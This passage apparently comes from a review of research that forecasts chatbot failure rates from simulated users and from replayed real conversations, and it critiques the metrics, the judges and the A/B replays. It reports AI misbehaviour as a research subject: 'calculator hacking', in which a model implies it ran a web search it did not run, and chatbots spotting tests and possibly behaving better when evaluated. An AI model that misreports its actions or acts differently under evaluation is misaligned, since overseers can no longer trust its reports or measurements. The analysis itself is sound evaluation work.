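Fine-tuning alone matched the real mix of failures less closely than two of the three prompted assistants did. Its divergence was 0.671, about what the two-category example gives when the simulated split is 93% to 7% and the real split is even. Prompted Llama and Kimi were somewhat closer, at 0.542 and 0.453, even though both caused too few failures. After three detector rounds, the divergence fell to 0.148, comparable to a simulated split of 75% to 25%.

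A simulator can therefore produce the right number of failures but the wrong mix of types. Too many repetitive questions can offset too few instances of bad advice, so the total still looks accurate. A developer who used the fine-tuned simulator at that stage would have estimated the overall failure rate well but prioritized fixes poorly.

Mode collapse is a possible reason. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more sessions eventually made the simulator's language more repetitive, and that the detector rounds restored much of the variety. If rare types of failure depend on users saying rare things, a simulator that sticks to common phrases will miss them. But they didn't test this link directly, and after the first round the divergence had hardly changed (0.630), although most of the recovery in vocabulary had already happened.

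Zhu and colleagues also give no baseline for the divergence. Two random samples of real sessions would differ slightly in their mix of failures, and measuring that difference would show how low a simulator's divergence could be expected to go. Mehri and colleagues made such a comparison for users' behaviour. Some failure types, such as messages cut off by a technical fault and misunderstandings caused by speech recognition, also depend more on the app than on the conversation. A text simulation has no audio, so speech recognition errors can't arise in it, however realistic the simulated user is.

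### The direction of change after an update

Zhu and colleagues also replayed an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The company had tried to reduce failures in three chatbots by training them further on simulated conversations that contained failures. The training didn't work, which makes this a useful test because a good simulator should have predicted that result.

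| Chatbot | Simulation: before and after | p-value | Real users: before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.65% to 3.25% | 0.005 | 2.71% to 3.56% | 0.001 |
| Model B | 2.42% to 2.87% | 0.026 | 2.32% to 2.64% | 0.178 |
| Model C | 1.78% to 2.13% | 0.044 | 1.54% to 1.42% | 0.511 |

The paper reports that each of the three models changed in the same direction in simulation as in production. The table contradicts this for Model C, whose failure rate rose in simulation but fell slightly with real users, though the fall is not statistically significant. The reported test results imply a 95% interval for the real change from a drop of about 0.5 percentage points to a rise of about 0.2, so Model C's real failure rate may have risen slightly. Even if it did, the simulated rise of 0.35 points probably overstates the change.

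Predicting the direction of change correctly for two of three updates is weak evidence, since guessing does at least that well half the time. Only Model A showed a clear change with real users, and the simulation predicted its direction correctly. A company could still have relied on the simulation to decide whether to release the updates, because the results weighed against all three and none brought a demonstrable improvement.

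In the same table, the simulated rates before the update were within 0.06, 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points of the real ones. After the update, the errors were 0.31, 0.23 and 0.71 points, and Model C's simulated rate was 50% higher than its real one. Three chatbots are too few to establish a pattern, but larger errors on changed chatbots would be a serious limitation, because developers mostly need forecasts for chatbots they have just changed.

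The test used the simulator that had only been fine-tuned, although other versions had better correlations. Zhu and colleagues also chose this A/B test after its results were known, partly because it had produced significant differences. Using the best simulator to forecast the results of a dozen or more updates before the real results were known would be far more informative.

### The judge and the session summaries

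All these comparisons depend on GPT-5's judgement of what counts as a failure. To check it, one person reviewed 100 real sessions in which GPT-5 had flagged 93 problems. The reviewer agreed with 42 of them and found 7 that it had missed, for a total of 49 failures. If that ratio holds in general, GPT-5 reports nearly twice as many failures as a person would, and the true rate in real sessions is closer to 1.6% than to 3.02%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more precise, with 28 of its 44 findings confirmed, but it missed 21 of the 49 failures. Zhu and colleagues preferred GPT-5 because it missed fewer.

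Using the same judge for real and simulated sessions removes some of the problem. If GPT-5 makes the same share of mistakes in both, the two failure rates are inflated alike and remain comparable. The review covered only real sessions, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 is wrong as often in simulated ones. The false alarms were concentrated in subjective failure types, such as lack of empathy or excessive praise, where GPT-5's verdict may well depend on how the user writes.

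For the ranking, a shared judge can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose GPT-5 tends to mistake the warm tone of one model family for flattery. It will do so whether the user is real or simulated, so those chatbots will have higher rates in both sets of sessions, and the correlation will rise even if the simulated users are unrealistic. This would benefit every simulator in the table and may partly explain why even the overly agreeable prompted assistants reached correlations of around 0.5 or 0.6. Measuring the effect would require people to label a sample of sessions from each chatbot.

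The simulators' instructions also included background on the real user and a summary of the session to be simulated, which covered what the user had gone on to talk about and in what mood. The prompted assistants appear to have received the same information, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between simulators. But it means the test measures how well a simulator reproduces a session it has been given a summary of, more than how well it predicts a new one.

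The summary could reveal the session's outcome as well as its topic. If it mentions that the user became frustrated with the chatbot, a simulator might act frustrated with any chatbot it talks to, which would bring the simulated failure level closer to the real one for the wrong reason. A company can still use the method before a release by taking summaries from sessions with the previous version, but this assumes that people bring the same concerns to the new version and react to it in similar ways. There would be no summaries for new users or for a product with no history. Running the simulators without the summary of the current session would show how much their accuracy depends on it.

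### Forecasts from production conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a new model to replay past conversations instead of simulating users, so their results show how well a forecast can do when the users' messages are real. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 judging the last reply in each conversation.

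They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which a model had already misbehaved. These prompts resemble the output of a generator that searches for failures, except that users wrote them.

The replayed conversations predicted the direction of change much better than the challenging prompts, which had been chosen because they caused failures and did little better than chance. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where they produced no failures with any model and so gave no direction. With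 smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The results for the level are harder to interpret. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure is not comparable with the Ash study's 0.818. Zhu and colleagues correlated one overall failure rate across chatbots, while Williams and colleagues correlated the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that reflects those differences will have a high correlation. Across the 27 predicted and real rates that the paper lists for disallowed content, the correlation is 0.89 for replay and 0.83 for reusing the previous model's real rate.

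In Williams and colleagues' preregistered test on GPT-5.4, replay did not predict misbehaviour rates better overall than the previous model's rates did. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. Replay did predict the level of the rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the real results.

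Adding up the nine kinds of disallowed content for GPT-5.4 brings out the difference between level and mix. (A reply can presumably fall into more than one category, so the totals are approximate.)

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Total per 100,000 replies | KL divergence from the real mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2 | 225 | 0.06 |
| Replay | 208 | 0.03 |
| Real rates | 274 | – |

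Replay was closer to the real mix of failures but further from the real total, and it got the direction of the total wrong. Its simulated total fell from 222 for GPT-5.2 to 208 for GPT-5.4, while the real total rose from 225 to 274. The two most common categories, sexual content and harassment, changed only slightly in relative terms, and replay predicted the wrong direction for both. A method can therefore score well on direction across categories and still be wrong about the overall number of failures.

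The category with the largest error was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. A perfect simulated user would have the same problem, because the missing failures depended on the tools, not on what users wrote.

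Forecasts are less accurate when they are based on old conversations rather than recent ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. In 64% of cases, they correctly identified which of two models would do better. UserLM-8b learned to imitate users from the same collection, so even a perfect imitation would differ from current users. Recent logs reduce the problem but don't remove it, because real failure rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models.

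Chatbots may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. Zhu and colleagues trained detectors to spot simulated sessions but did not check whether the chatbots themselves could. If a chatbot behaves better with users it recognises as simulated, its measured failure rate will be too low, however varied those users' messages are.

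### Pretrained models without fine-tuning

No published study appears to have compared the failures that a pretrained model finds without fine-tuning with the failures recorded for a deployed chatbot. The simulators in the Ash study are all assistants or started out as one, and the small fine-tuned model in the OSHIAI study also started out as an assistant. UserLM-8b started from a pretrained model, but its results reflect extensive fine-tuning, and the comparisons with people cover customer service tasks. Perez and colleagues used a pretrained generator without fine-tuning but had no real users to compare it with.

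The experiment would be simple for anyone with Zhu and colleagues' data. A pretrained model could play the user and continue real session histories with the same 14 chatbots. The same judge could score the sessions, and the failure rates could be added to the same table. The result is hard to predict. Such a model has had no training in being agreeable, which should help it elicit failures at a realistic rate. But it may also lose track of a long session or ignore the user's background, and UserLM's results on τ²-bench show that a confused user can cause many failures.
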